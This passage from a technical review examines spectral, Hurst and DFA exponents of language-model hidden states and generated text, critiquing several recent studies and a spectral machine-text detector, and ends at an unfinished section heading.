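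Three runs of one design with different random seeds had almost identical spectra, so the differences between batch sizes are probably not random variation between runs. For most of the 12-layer designs, the spectra came from about 34 million hidden states, so sampling error is unlikely to be a serious problem. In one plotted example, α put all the runs in the right order even though the most efficient batch size was 4 and smaller ones were available, so α was not just a proxy for batch size.

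It is less clear whether α is a better predictor than validation loss, which every training run already records. The loss after 20% of training might also predict which run will end up best. Runs with different batch sizes had different spectra even when their losses were equal, so α contains information that the loss lacks. But we can't tell from the correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 whether that information improves the prediction. That would require comparing α and the loss directly at the same checkpoint.

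Liu and colleagues measured efficiency in tokens rather than time or money. Small batches can need fewer tokens but use the hardware less efficiently. The researchers also haven't tested whether early α predicts anything about the finished model other than how quickly it reaches a given loss.

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 when they combined the 12-layer designs, but they first rescaled α within each design so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. If α ran from 0.6 to 0.7 in one design and from 0.8 to 1.0 in another, values of 0.65 and 0.9 would both become 0.5. The rescaling removes the differences between designs, which are all a researcher would have when comparing two unrelated models, so the correlation doesn't show that α can rank designs.

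To compare designs, Liu and colleagues used other parts of the spectrum. They looked at how each improvement changed the largest eigenvalues and the spectrum of the gradients, which are used to update the model's parameters. Using separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens mainly changed the activations, while restricting how far back attention could reach mainly changed the gradients. These differences may help explain why an improvement works, but the researchers already knew from the token counts and training speeds which changes had helped.

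### Why a larger α sometimes goes with better results

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous found that a smaller α was better. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, they reported what looks like the opposite. There, α was higher in models that did better on new data. It was below 1 and rose from layer to layer and during fine-tuning.

The two findings may not conflict, because they concern different outcomes at different times. Spectral Lens relates α early in pretraining to how many more tokens a run will need. The workshop paper relates α to how well a model generalises, and follows it into fine-tuning. A run could have a flat tail early because the model is learning many directions at once, and a steeper spectrum later, when its variance is concentrated in the most useful ones. Similarly, in the checkpoints that Li and colleagues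 studied, α fell and then rose while accuracy improved.

The choice of which ranks to fit could also explain part of the difference. Spectral Lens excludes the largest eigenvalues from its fit. If learning makes those eigenvalues larger, a fit that includes them will give a higher α, even if the tail has become flatter.

Depth is another possible cause. The workshop paper reports that α rises across layers, so comparisons that mix layers could associate a high α with the better features of deep layers, as in the experiments on image networks. Spectral Lens compares runs at the same layer.

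These explanations don't resolve every disagreement. The workshop paper reports that α rises during fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation lower it. Differences in the data, models or choice of hidden states might explain this. To find out, researchers could compute α on the same set of runs for both the whole spectrum and the tail, early and late in training, and compare each value with training speed and final accuracy.

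### When a comparison is fair

Researchers used α successfully in both the Barlow Twins and batch-size experiments. In each, they trained one design repeatedly, changed a few settings, and measured α the same way each time, so little besides those settings could have caused differences in α.

Even then, α has no fixed target value. The best value was near 1 in the Barlow Twins experiments, while in Spectral Lens it was the lowest in each group of runs. Anyone using α for a new design should first train a few small models to completion and check whether a higher or lower α is better, at which layer and at what stage of training. The results would justify using α on similar runs, but not on a model with a different architecture or training method.

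Unrelated language models differ in width, architecture, training data and post-training, any of which could change α without a matching change in quality. There is also less need for α in language models than in image networks. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a way to compare image networks without labels because the self-supervised loss didn't show which network was best. A language model's loss on new text requires no labels and directly measures how well the model predicts. Models that divide text into different tokens need a common unit, such as loss per character, but that is easier to arrange than a fair comparison of exponents.

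## What do exponents along the sequence of hidden states show?

Unlike α, the frequency exponent β and the Hurst exponent H depend on the order of the tokens. Two studies from 2026 report distinctive values of these exponents for hidden states. One links H to reasoning in GPT-2-medium, but its recorded hidden states differed between conditions only because the texts differed. The other reports an exponent known from turbulence, but with the opposite sign. The exponent's size comes mostly from subtracting neighbouring hidden states before computing the spectrum.

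### From hidden states to an exponent

A layer with 1,024 dimensions gives 1,024 series for the same text, and researchers usually average either their spectra or their exponents. Researchers can instead reduce each hidden state to a single number. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) uses the length (norm) of the vector at each generated token and adds up the power at the lowest frequencies. Unlike a slope, that total grows with the number of tokens, so the study also gives it per token.

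Eight values are enough to follow both calculations:

2, −1, 1, 2, −2, −1, 1, −2

Their mean is already zero. The list of powers at each frequency is called a periodogram. To get the power at 2/8 cycle per token, we multiply the values by a cosine wave of that frequency (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0) and add the products, which gives −2. The matching sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1) also gives −2. The power is the sum of the two squares divided by the number of values, (4 + 4)/8 = 1. The same steps at the other frequencies give:

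| Frequency | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.17 | 1.00 | 6.83 | 2.00 |

A straight line through these points on log-log axes has a slope of 0.80, so β is −0.80. Since H = (β + 1)/2 for stationary noise, H is 0.10, which would mean high values tend to be followed by low ones.

For DFA, we compute the running total: 2, 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, 2, 0. With windows of four, the best line through 2, 1, 2, 4 leaves deviations of 0.8, −0.9, −0.6 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 2.3. The best line through 2, 1, 2, 0 leaves deviations whose squares add up to 1.5. The typical deviation F(4) is √(3.8/8) = 0.689. A single line through all eight totals gives F(8) = 1.021. Doubling the window therefore multiplies F by 1.48, so H = log 1.48 / log 2 = 0.57, which would mean that the values are almost independent.

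The same eight numbers give an H of 0.10 or 0.57, depending on the method. Eight tokens are too few for a publishable estimate, but the discrepancy shrinks only slowly as the series gets longer.

### Why short series mislead

A longer series does not make a periodogram less noisy, because extra tokens add frequencies without making the power estimate at each one more accurate. For random noise, that estimate has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. Stanisz, Drożdż and Kwapień (2024), in *Complex systems approach to natural language*, reduce the noise by cutting each series into segments and averaging their periodograms, which loses the lowest frequencies. Averaging over dimensions also helps, but less than the number of dimensions suggests, because they all come from the same text.

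DFA has a different weakness. Carpena, Gómez-Extremera and Bernaola-Galván (2021), in *On the Validity of Detrended Fluctuation Analysis at Short Scales*, show that the method overestimates H when the windows are short. A line fits a few points too closely, so F starts too low and then rises too fast. For white noise with a variance of 1, the exact average of F² in windows of length L is (L² − 4)/(15L):

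| Window length | F² | H from this window and the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 | |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.050 | 0.54 |
| 32 | 2.125 | 0.51 |

A line through all four points gives 0.565, although the true H is 0.5. A longer series would not remove this error, because the error depends on the length of the windows. With windows of 3 to 12, which are common in heart-rate research, Carpena and colleagues found an average estimate of about 0.7 for white noise and about 0.5 for series whose true H was 0.1. *Consistency of detrended fluctuation analysis* (2016) discusses a correction factor, but the factor depends on H, which is what we are trying to estimate.

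Correlations between neighbouring tokens cause a larger error. Suppose the correlation between values k tokens apart is ρ^k, which decays so fast that the series has no long-range dependence and its true H is 0.5. Carpena and colleagues give a formula that converts any such correlation pattern into F. With the four windows above, the formula gives an H of 0.67 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.73 for ρ = 0.3. An estimate of 0.7 from short windows may therefore reflect only a weak correlation between neighbouring tokens.

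Trends and cycles also raise the estimate of H. Mangalam and Likens (2025), in *Precision in Brief*, tested DFA on artificial series of 32 to 1,024 values. A drift of 0.005 per step could push the estimate above 1 in series of 512 values, even when the true H was below 0.5. One source of drift in GPT-2's hidden states is the vector the model adds for each position in the text. Subtracting a dimension's average over the text doesn't remove this component, which acts as a trend if it changes smoothly along the text.

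Repetition can lower the estimate instead. If the hidden states repeated exactly every five tokens, the running total would repeat too, and F would stop growing once the windows were much longer than five tokens. H would then depend mostly on the length of the repeated phrase.

Researchers disagree about which window sizes to use. *Fractal Analysis of Human Gait Variability via Stride Interval Time Series* recommends starting at four values and, for series of 128 values or fewer, going up to half the series length. Mangalam and Likens mention that windows from 8 values to a tenth of the series may be more reliable. For 256 tokens that means 8 to 25, a range too narrow to tell a power law from a gentle curve. They also say DFA needs at least about 500 values. For shorter series they recommend a Bayesian method, which was reasonably accurate with as few as 64 values when the true H was above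 0.5. But that method assumes a particular long-range pattern, and short-range correlations can distort its estimates too.

### Reasoning, repetition and damage in GPT-2-medium

Ugail and Howard used the four windows in the table above on series of 256 tokens. They compared five conditions, with 15 generated texts, or trials, in each:

- Reasoning: prompts that ask for a proof, a plan or an explanation.
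- Repetition: prompts that ask the model to repeat a word or phrase.
- Noisy sampling: the reasoning prompts, with the temperature raised from 1.0 to 2.5 so that the model often picks unlikely tokens.
- Pruned heads: the reasoning prompts, after removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of layers 20 to 23.
- Weight noise: the reasoning prompts, after adding random noise to the weights in those same layers.

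They measured H and a quantity they call metastability. To compute metastability, they filtered the 128 series to keep only swings lasting about 7 to 20 tokens, then measured how closely the series moved together at each token. Metastability is the standard deviation of that agreement over the text. In brain research, high values indicate that regions keep moving in and out of sync.

| Condition | H | Tuned H | Metastability | Composite (standard error) |
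|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 (0.077) |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 (0.098) |
| Noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 (0.063) |
| Pruned heads | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 (0.088) |
| Weight noise | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 (0.078) |

The values of H are close together, and short-range correlation alone can produce all of them with these windows. A ρ of 0.2 gives almost exactly the H for repetition, and a ρ just below 0.3 gives the H for reasoning. White noise would give an H of about 0.565. The results therefore show that neighbouring hidden states resemble each other, slightly more in the reasoning texts, but they aren't evidence of long-range dependence.

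The composite makes the differences look much larger. Ugail and Howard first convert H into a score that is highest at 0.7, a value they take from recordings of awake brains:

tuned H = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²))

They then standardise tuned H and metastability by subtracting the mean over all 75 trials and dividing by the standard deviation, and average the two results. A difference of 0.002 in metastability can therefore change the average a lot if metastability varies little between trials.

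The tuning step also changes what the score measures. Mean H is almost equally far from the target of 0.7 for reasoning (0.021 above) and repetition (0.028 below). Putting those means into the formula gives 0.990 for reasoning and 0.983 for repetition. The reported averages, 0.986 and 0.891, are much further apart because Ugail and Howard applied the formula to each trial before averaging, and trials far from 0.7 in either direction lower the score. If H is roughly normally distributed, the reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.07 between repetition trials and 0.014 between reasoning trials. Tuned H therefore mostly reflects how much H varied between repetition trials, as would be expected if the model repeated phrases of different lengths.

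### Do the differences come from the model or the text?

Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which come before them. The damage could affect the recorded layers only by changing the tokens the model generated and then read back as input. If they had given the damaged and intact models the same text, the recordings would have been identical.

The same reasoning applies to the other conditions. Temperature affects only the choice of the next token, and the repetition condition changes only the prompt and the sampling settings. Layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2-medium had the same weights in all five conditions, so every difference in the table comes from differences in the texts those layers processed. Knowing that hidden states separate such texts could still be useful, but simpler statistics of the text, such as how often words repeat, might separate them just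 as well.

Ugail and Howard accept that the effects of damage are "propagated", and recommend recording from the damaged layers too. Yet they interpret the lower metastability after damage as impaired coordination, and compare it with that of minimally conscious patients. One of their checks fits this interpretation poorly. When they recomputed the composite from layers 1 and 4 alone, the pruned model scored higher than the intact one (0.444 versus 0.196), but it scored lower when they used layers 7 and 10 (0.115 versus 0.417).

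The statistical tests don't match the table either. The composite for reasoning exceeds the one for repetition by 0.986. Combining their standard errors gives √(0.077² + 0.098²) = 0.125, so the t-statistic should be about 7.9, but the paper reports 2.48 and calls the difference non-significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all five conditions, the table implies an F-statistic of about 22.6, but the paper reports 3.75. The paper's interquartile ranges for individual trials are roughly consistent with the table's standard errors, so the error is probably in the tests.

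If so, the composite separates these conditions better than the paper claims, but not as well as a t-statistic of 7.9 suggests, because the 15 trials in each condition were drawn at random with replacement from a set of ten prompts and so included only about eight different prompts on average. Ugail and Howard recommend treating prompts as random effects.

They also note that the conditions differ in vocabulary, randomness and repetition as well as in reasoning, so they can't attribute the differences to reasoning itself. They chose the target of 0.7, the frequency band and the equal weighting without a theory of how these should apply to transformers. The composite is relative to the 75 trials, so it has no meaning on its own, and they haven't yet compared it with the quality of the model's answers. They say it doesn't measure consciousness.

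### An exponent of 5/3

In *Turbulence-like 5/3 spectral scaling in contextual representations of language*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed much longer series, of 1,200 tokens each, from about 6,700 texts in Chinese, English, German and Japanese. About half were research papers, news reports, film reviews and other texts written by people, and the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rest. They took the hidden states from a GPT-style open model from OpenAI for English and from versions of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, for the other languages.

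To reduce the effect of slow drift, they analysed the differences between consecutive tokens' final-layer vectors rather than the vectors themselves. They computed the spectrum of these differences in every dimension and fitted a line over frequencies from 0.02 to 0.2 of the maximum. If the maximum is the usual 1/2 cycle per token, this range covers swings lasting 10 to 100 tokens.

The slope was close to 5/3 in all four languages, for both human and AI texts. More than 90% of the dimensions had slopes within 10% of that value, so a few large dimensions can't explain it. Yang and colleagues did not find this slope after shuffling the hidden states or when using static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs.

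Yang and colleagues compare their spectrum to that of turbulence, where the energy of swirling motion at different scales follows f^(−5/3), and suggest that language models combine meaning across scales without favouring any one of them. But their spectrum rises with frequency, as f^(+5/3), while the turbulence spectrum falls.

Subtracting neighbours causes most of that rise. It multiplies the power at frequency f by

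4 sin²(πf)

This factor is small at low frequencies because a slow wave barely changes from one token to the next. It rises about 97-fold, from 0.0039 at f = 0.01 to 0.382 at f = 0.1. White noise has a flat spectrum, so after the subtraction its power would also rise about 97-fold over this range, with a slope of almost exactly 2.

The slope of 5/3 that Yang and colleagues found means that power rises by a factor of 10^(5/3), or about 46, when the frequency rises tenfold. Dividing this by the factor of 97 shows that the power of the original hidden states falls by about half over the same range. In terms of exponents, 5/3 − 2 = −1/3, so β is about 1/3 and H is about 2/3. Stanisz and colleagues' formulas for fractional noise and its running sum, β = 2H − 1 and β = 2H + 1, also differ by 2.

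| Series | Spectrum of the series | Spectrum of its differences |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Flat | Rises as f^2 |
| Hidden states | Falls as f^(−1/3) | Rises as f^(5/3) |
| Turbulent velocity | Falls as f^(−5/3) | Rises as f^(1/3) |

Whichever column we use, hidden states are much closer to white noise than to turbulence.

The subtraction also makes the results look more uniform. A slope within 10% of 5/3 lies between 1.50 and 1.83, which corresponds to a β between about 0.17 and 0.50. Across dimensions, the exponent that the paper reports is therefore consistent to within 10%, but the exponent of the hidden states is consistent only to within 50%.

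The controls still support a more modest finding, that hidden states 10 to 100 tokens apart are weakly related. This assumes that Yang and colleagues shuffled the hidden states before subtracting neighbours, as their description suggests. The shuffled states should then have a slope of about 2, and the slope in the original order was lower, at 5/3. This is better evidence than an H from windows of 4 to 32 tokens, because the series are almost five times as long and the fit leaves out the fastest fluctuations. It doesn't distinguish human writing from AI writing, because their spectra were nearly the same.

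After the slopes are converted to β, the slow fluctuations are strongest in the middle layers of the English and Chinese models, where the slope was lowest and β therefore highest, although Yang and colleagues say that the scaling becomes most consistent in deep layers, where the model has taken in the most context. In the English model, the slope was about 1.5 (β = 0.5) from layer 7 to layer 19 and moved to 5/3 (β = 1/3) only near the end. In the German and Japanese models, β rose from about 0.15 in the middle layers to 1/3 at the end.

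### What keeps distant hidden states alike

A spectrum doesn't show what the slow fluctuations represent. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) investigated this by measuring the autocorrelation of hidden states, without fitting an exponent. They calculated it as the average dot product between standardised hidden states a given number of tokens apart. For a stationary series, the autocorrelation carries the same information as the power spectrum, and a slow decay with distance corresponds to strong low frequencies.

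In five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, autocorrelation summed over all distances grew with depth. Some of this growth came from each text's average hidden state, which makes any two tokens in a text somewhat alike regardless of their order. After Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted that average, the total roughly levelled off in the second half of the network. The adjusted total is the one to compare with β and H, because the methods for estimating them also discard the average of each series.

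They then looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In deeper layers, a typical feature stayed active for more consecutive tokens, and this duration correlated strongly with the autocorrelation. Shuffling the tokens' positions removed most of the increase with depth, so the increase wasn't just due to features being active more often in deeper layers.

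Deleting features from the hidden states tested the link more directly. Across many stretches of text, deleting one long-lasting feature per stretch lowered the autocorrelation there by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the texts. Deleting a feature that was active only briefly lowered it by at most 0.7%. No single feature accounts for most of the effect, but deleting all the active ones lowered the autocorrelation by 44% to 68%.

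A small transformer trained on artificial sentences shows how such features can produce something like a power law. A program generated each 32-token sentence from a tree of hidden symbols, in which one symbol governed 2 tokens, the symbol above it 4, the next 8, and so on. In the trained model, the autocorrelation fell in steps near distances of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, where two tokens stop sharing a symbol. Because these distances double, the steps are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. A straight line drawn through them would give an exponent but would not show the units that produced it.

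## What do exponents of generated text show?

Researchers can compute an exponent from a model's output without access to its hidden states, but they first have to turn the words into numbers, and the exponent depends on the encoding they choose. It also depends on the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its predicted probabilities, so one model with fixed weights can produce texts with very different exponents.

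### Turning words into numbers

The simplest encodings turn text into numbers without a language model. *Robustness of sentence length measures in written texts* (2018) uses sentence lengths. Six length series from one book all gave an H close to 0.8, other books gave about 0.75, and shuffled series gave about 0.5. Montemurro and Pury (2002), in *Long-range fractal correlations in literary corpora*, replaced each word with its rank in a frequency list. They still found long-range dependence when they kept only the words ranked 100 to 2,000, so the dependence doesn't come mainly from the most common or the rarest words.

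Two encodings can agree without being independent evidence. Stanisz and colleagues found that books with a high H for sentence lengths also tend to have a high H for the gaps between punctuation marks, but the two series overlap because sentences end with punctuation marks.

Different encodings of the same text can also give different results. For example, this text has 16 words: "Prince met prince. Prince fought prince. The rain fell on the fields, the town, the river." One encoding marks each "prince" as 1 and every other word as 0, and another does the same for "the". Each word occurs four times, so both series have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. In windows of four words, the counts are 3, 1, 0 and 0 for "prince" (variance 1.5) and 0, 1, 1 and 2 for "the" (variance 0.5).

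The variance of a word's count in a window of t words grows as t^(2H). When the window lengthens from one word to four, the variance grows 8-fold for "prince", so H = log 8 / (2 log 4) = 0.75. For "the" it grows 2.7-fold, so H is 0.35.

Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti (2012), in *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts*, did this calculation on ten novels. In *War and Peace*, H was 0.84 for the word "prince", 0.78 for vowels and 0.70 for the letter "e". In the other nine novels, H for vowels ranged from 0.59 to 0.81.

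Every "prince" contains an "e", so the letter should eventually show at least as much long-range dependence as the word. Altmann and colleagues explain that this appears only in long texts, because many other words also contain the letter. Suppose a long-range component with H = 0.84 supplies 1% of a series' variance in windows of one letter (t = 1), and independent noise supplies the rest. The long-range component then exceeds the noise only in windows longer than about 860 letters. A fit to shorter windows would give a lower H for the same book.

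Whether human or generated text has the larger exponent can depend on the method. In *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018) trained several older kinds of model on Wikipedia articles and generated a million words from each. They measured how the variance of character counts grows with window length, how the standard deviation of each word's count grows with its mean (Taylor's law), and how fast correlations in the clustering of rare words fade with distance.

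| Text | Character counts | Taylor's law | Fading of rare-word correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | 1 | 0.5 | No correlation |
| Wikipedia | 1.32 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 5-gram model | 1.00 | 0.50 | No correlation |
| LSTM with a cache | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four, produced no long-range dependence. The LSTM, a neural network design that predates transformers, showed less long-range dependence than Wikipedia by the first two measures. It showed more by the third, where its exponent was smaller, meaning that correlations faded more slowly. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii noticed that the LSTM tended to repeat words locally, which may have affected the three measures differently.

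### Log-probabilities of human text

A language model provides a less arbitrary encoding. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the negative logarithm of that probability measures how surprising the token is. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) scored human texts this way with Google's PaLM 2. It used the first 2,000 tokens of long documents and standardised the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

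They estimated H from rescaled ranges rather than DFA. This method takes the running total of deviations from the mean, finds its range over n tokens, and divides that range by the standard deviation of the values. The ratio grows as n^H, and they found H = 0.70 ± 0.09. They also computed a self-similarity exponent, S, from the chance that the running total of the scores is almost unchanged after τ tokens. This chance falls as τ^(-S). S was 0.59 ± 0.08, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary random walk.

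A third exponent, J, casts doubt on the value of 0.70. J describes how the standard deviation of changes in the running total grows with the number of tokens. According to a formula in the same paper, J should equal H whenever H is above 0.5, but it was 0.49 ± 0.08, about what independent values would give.

| Type of text | H | J |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 0.65 | 0.44 |
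| Web pages (OpenWeb) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Legal texts | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Web pages (PileCC) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Computer code | 0.79 | 0.49 |

H exceeds J by about 0.2 to 0.3 in every row. Rescaled ranges tend to overestimate H in short series, and subtracting a text's mean can lower J, so either exponent could be inaccurate. The differences between rows are probably more reliable than the values themselves. For example, the low H for mathematics makes sense because each document in that dataset is a list of unrelated questions.

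These scores depend on the text and the model that scores it. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues scored the same texts with 12 models, the median H ranged only from 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.50 to 0.79 across types of text. The text therefore seems to matter more than the model, at least among these 12.

But the exponent doesn't directly measure how far back the words depend on one another. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, each token's surprise would be its expected surprise plus an error that nobody could predict from earlier tokens, so the errors would be uncorrelated. Any long-range dependence in surprise would then have to involve the expected surprise, for instance because the text alternates between predictable and difficult passages. With a real model, some passages may be difficult only because the model knows little about their subject.

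The small differences between scoring models still turned out to be informative. A common way to compare models is bits per byte, which measures how well a model could compress a text. It explained 68.5% of the variation in the 12 models' average scores on two benchmarks without worked examples. Adding H to the reciprocal of bits per byte raised this to 85.2%. (Both figures are adjusted R².)

However, the 12 models came from only three families. All four T5 models had an H of 0.64, even though the largest had about 45 times as many parameters as the smallest. Every PaLM and PaLM 2 model had an H of at least 0.66. H could therefore have improved the prediction partly by identifying the family. A stronger test would predict the scores of models from a family that was not used to choose the formula.

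### Does generated text have the same exponents?

Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, applied the method to more than 240,000 articles generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B at three temperatures. They used seven prompting methods, which ranged from continuing a short opening to working from long excerpts of a human article. They cut each generated article and its human counterpart to 400 tokens.

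Human text had an H of about 0.65. When pretrained models continued a text at a temperature of 1, their H and S were somewhat higher than in human text, but larger models came closer. Instruction-tuned models had a higher H than human text at lower temperatures.

Averaged over all settings for the instruction-tuned models, H was close to the human value. It ranged from about 4% lower for legislation to 7% higher for scientific papers. But the averages hide a wide spread, since H varied much more across collections of generated text than across collections of human text. Of the factors they examined, the prompting method was the most informative about H:

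| Factor | Share of the uncertainty in H that it removes |
|---|---|
| Prompting method | 19.7% |
| Type of text | 7.2% |
| Model that wrote the text | 4.8% |
| Temperature | 4.3% |
| Model that scored the text | 1.7% |

How a model was prompted therefore predicts H better than which of the three models was used. More information in the prompt didn't always make the text more human-like, since articles written from a summary had a less human-like S than articles written from a list of keywords.

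H also tended to be higher in collections of articles that Gemini rated as lower in quality. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner offer repetition as an explanation, since a text that repeats itself endlessly has an H close to 1. A very high H is therefore a warning sign, although other research treats long-range dependence as a desirable property of language.

Each exponent in the study describes a collection of texts with the same settings. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner warn that the exponents may be unreliable for individual documents, so they do not claim that H alone can identify a machine-written article.

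### How temperature changes the correlations

Raising the temperature, T, makes unlikely tokens more common because the model divides its raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. If one token is four times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 16 times as likely at T = 0.5 and twice as likely at T = 2. Low temperatures often produce loops of repeated phrases, and high temperatures produce gibberish.

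Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Critical Phase Transition in a Large Language Model*, measured what happens in between. They generated texts with GPT-2, labelled each word with its part of speech, and calculated how much more often than expected two proper nouns occur a given distance apart. They extended the work to larger models in a June 2026 revision, *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, and found three patterns in Pythia-160M:

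- At T = 0.4, the correlation levelled off at a positive value and stayed there however far apart the words were.
- At T = 1, it fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.2.
- At T = 1.6, it fell clearly faster, though they could not tell whether the decay was exponential.

For a stationary series, a correlation exponent of 0.2 corresponds to an H of 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9, well above the 0.70 from log-probabilities. At low temperatures, H is a poor description of the text because repetition gives the frequency spectrum sharp peaks that no single slope can describe. For example, a phrase that repeats every nine words produces peaks at multiples of 1/9.

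To locate the change, they added up the correlations over all pairs of positions and divided by the text length, N. The total kept growing with N at temperatures below about 1 and levelled off above that. By their formula, this total is N times the variance, between texts, of the share of words that are proper nouns. Suppose half the texts repeat a phrase in which one word in four is a proper noun, and the other half repeat a phrase with none. The variance is then 0.0156, so the total is 8 for 512 words and 16 for 1,024. A growing total therefore shows that texts remain different from one another as they get longer, but not that distant words within a text depend on each other in any complex way.

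Two other papers used word or token embeddings, fixed vectors that represent vocabulary items. *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) had two models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* and measured the similarity of word vectors at different distances in the text. *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured susceptibility, defined here as text length times the variance across texts of each text's average embedding.

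| Study | Models | Text length | Texts per temperature | Temperature at which behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues, first version | GPT-2 | 512 words | 160,000 | About 1 |
| Nakaishi and colleagues, 2026 revision | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Up to 1,024 words | 10,000 (160,000 for the correlation curves) | About 1 |
| Mikhaylovskiy | Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini | 10,000 tokens | 10 | About 0.8 |
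| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | About 300 tokens | 1,000 | About 1.4 |

The temperatures in the last column aren't directly comparable. If we doubled all of a model's raw scores, it would behave at T = 2 exactly as it had behaved at T = 1. Training can sharpen a model's predictions in a similar way. Mikhaylovskiy tested temperatures 0.3 apart, so his results show only that the change happens somewhere between 0.7 and 1.0.

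His results also depend on the fit window. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, he found power-law correlations only up to distances of about 2,000 words. When he fitted Qwen's texts over 1 to 6,000 words, a power law did not fit reliably better than an exponential at any temperature. Texts of 300 or 1,000 words are too short to reveal this.

Ruan and colleagues found that susceptibility peaked near T = 1.4, that larger models had higher peaks, and that the peak differed between types of prompt. They fitted a power law to the rise on each side and got an exponent of about 0.1, which means that moving ten times closer to the peak temperature would increase susceptibility by only 26%. Some peak would be expected if all the samples continue the same prompt, because the texts are almost identical near T = 0 and all equally random at very high temperatures.

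In trained models, it is hard to separate the effect of temperature from imperfections in what the model has learned. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial languages whose next-token probabilities can be calculated exactly. A tree of hidden symbols generates each text, as in Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial sentences. In the paper's main experiment, with texts of 1,024 tokens, the information that one token gives about another fell roughly as a power law with the distance between them at every temperature tested, and the exponent rose smoothly with temperature.

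A simplified, two-symbol version of their model shows why. Tokens r positions apart are about 2 log₂ r steps apart in the tree. If each step multiplies the correlation by q, the shared information, which is proportional to the correlation squared, falls as r^(4 log₂ q). The decay exponent is 0.6 when q = 0.9 and 2.1 when q = 0.7. A higher temperature lowers q, so the exponent increases even though the language and the tree stay the same.

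### Detecting machine text from its spectrum

*SpecDetect* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses frequency spectra to identify machine-written text. It computes the log-probability of each token under a separate language model, subtracts the text's mean, and takes the spectrum of the result. Three features measuring the strength of the fluctuations separated human from machine text well, and human text fluctuated more. Features measuring the spectrum's shape, such as its average frequency, overlapped heavily between the two. The detector therefore uses total spectral energy, the sum of the power over all frequencies.

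Despite its name, this quantity contains almost no information about frequency. By Parseval's identity, the total power of a series equals the sum of its squared values. For the series 2, −1, 1, 2, −2, −1, 1, −2, both are 20, and they stay at 20 if the values are reordered. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains the detector as a measure of variance. Human writers choose unlikely tokens more often than models do, and each one causes a sharp drop in log-probability, which raises the variance. SpecDetect's success is therefore not evidence that human and machine text have different frequency exponents.

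SpecDetect's energy score also depends on text length, because the formula doesn't divide the power by the number of tokens. Doubling a text's length at the same variance makes its score four times as large. The experiments in the 2026 analysis compared texts of matched length, but anyone using the detector on ordinary documents would have to correct for length.

Averaged over 12 source models and three datasets, SpecDetect had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.760 for the average log-probability. Most of that advantage came from older models:

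| Model that wrote the text | Average log-probability | SpecDetect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.665 | 0.908 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Claude 3 | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.797 | 0.805 |

The 2026 analysis found that SpecDetect's scores correlated less with average-probability scores than the average-probability scores did with one another. This is plausible, since SpecDetect measures variance and the others mostly measure an average. Still, a single component accounted for 84% of the variation among the detectors' scores on one dataset, so the two kinds of score contain much of the same information.

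Longer texts help SpecDetect more than they help the average-based scores. It was weak on texts of 30 words, which may contain few or no surprising tokens, and improved as texts grew to 150 words. On single sentences from one collection, its AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.909 for average log-probability. When GPT-4 polished individual words in human texts, SpecDetect ranked the polished version as more machine-like only 53% of the time, little better than chance. When GPT-4 instead wrote a continuous completion, this rose to 81%.

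Above a temperature of about 1.2, machine text sometimes fluctuated more than human text, so the detector would rank the two in the wrong order. Anyone who sets the temperature can therefore change the score without changing the model.

### From the text back to the model

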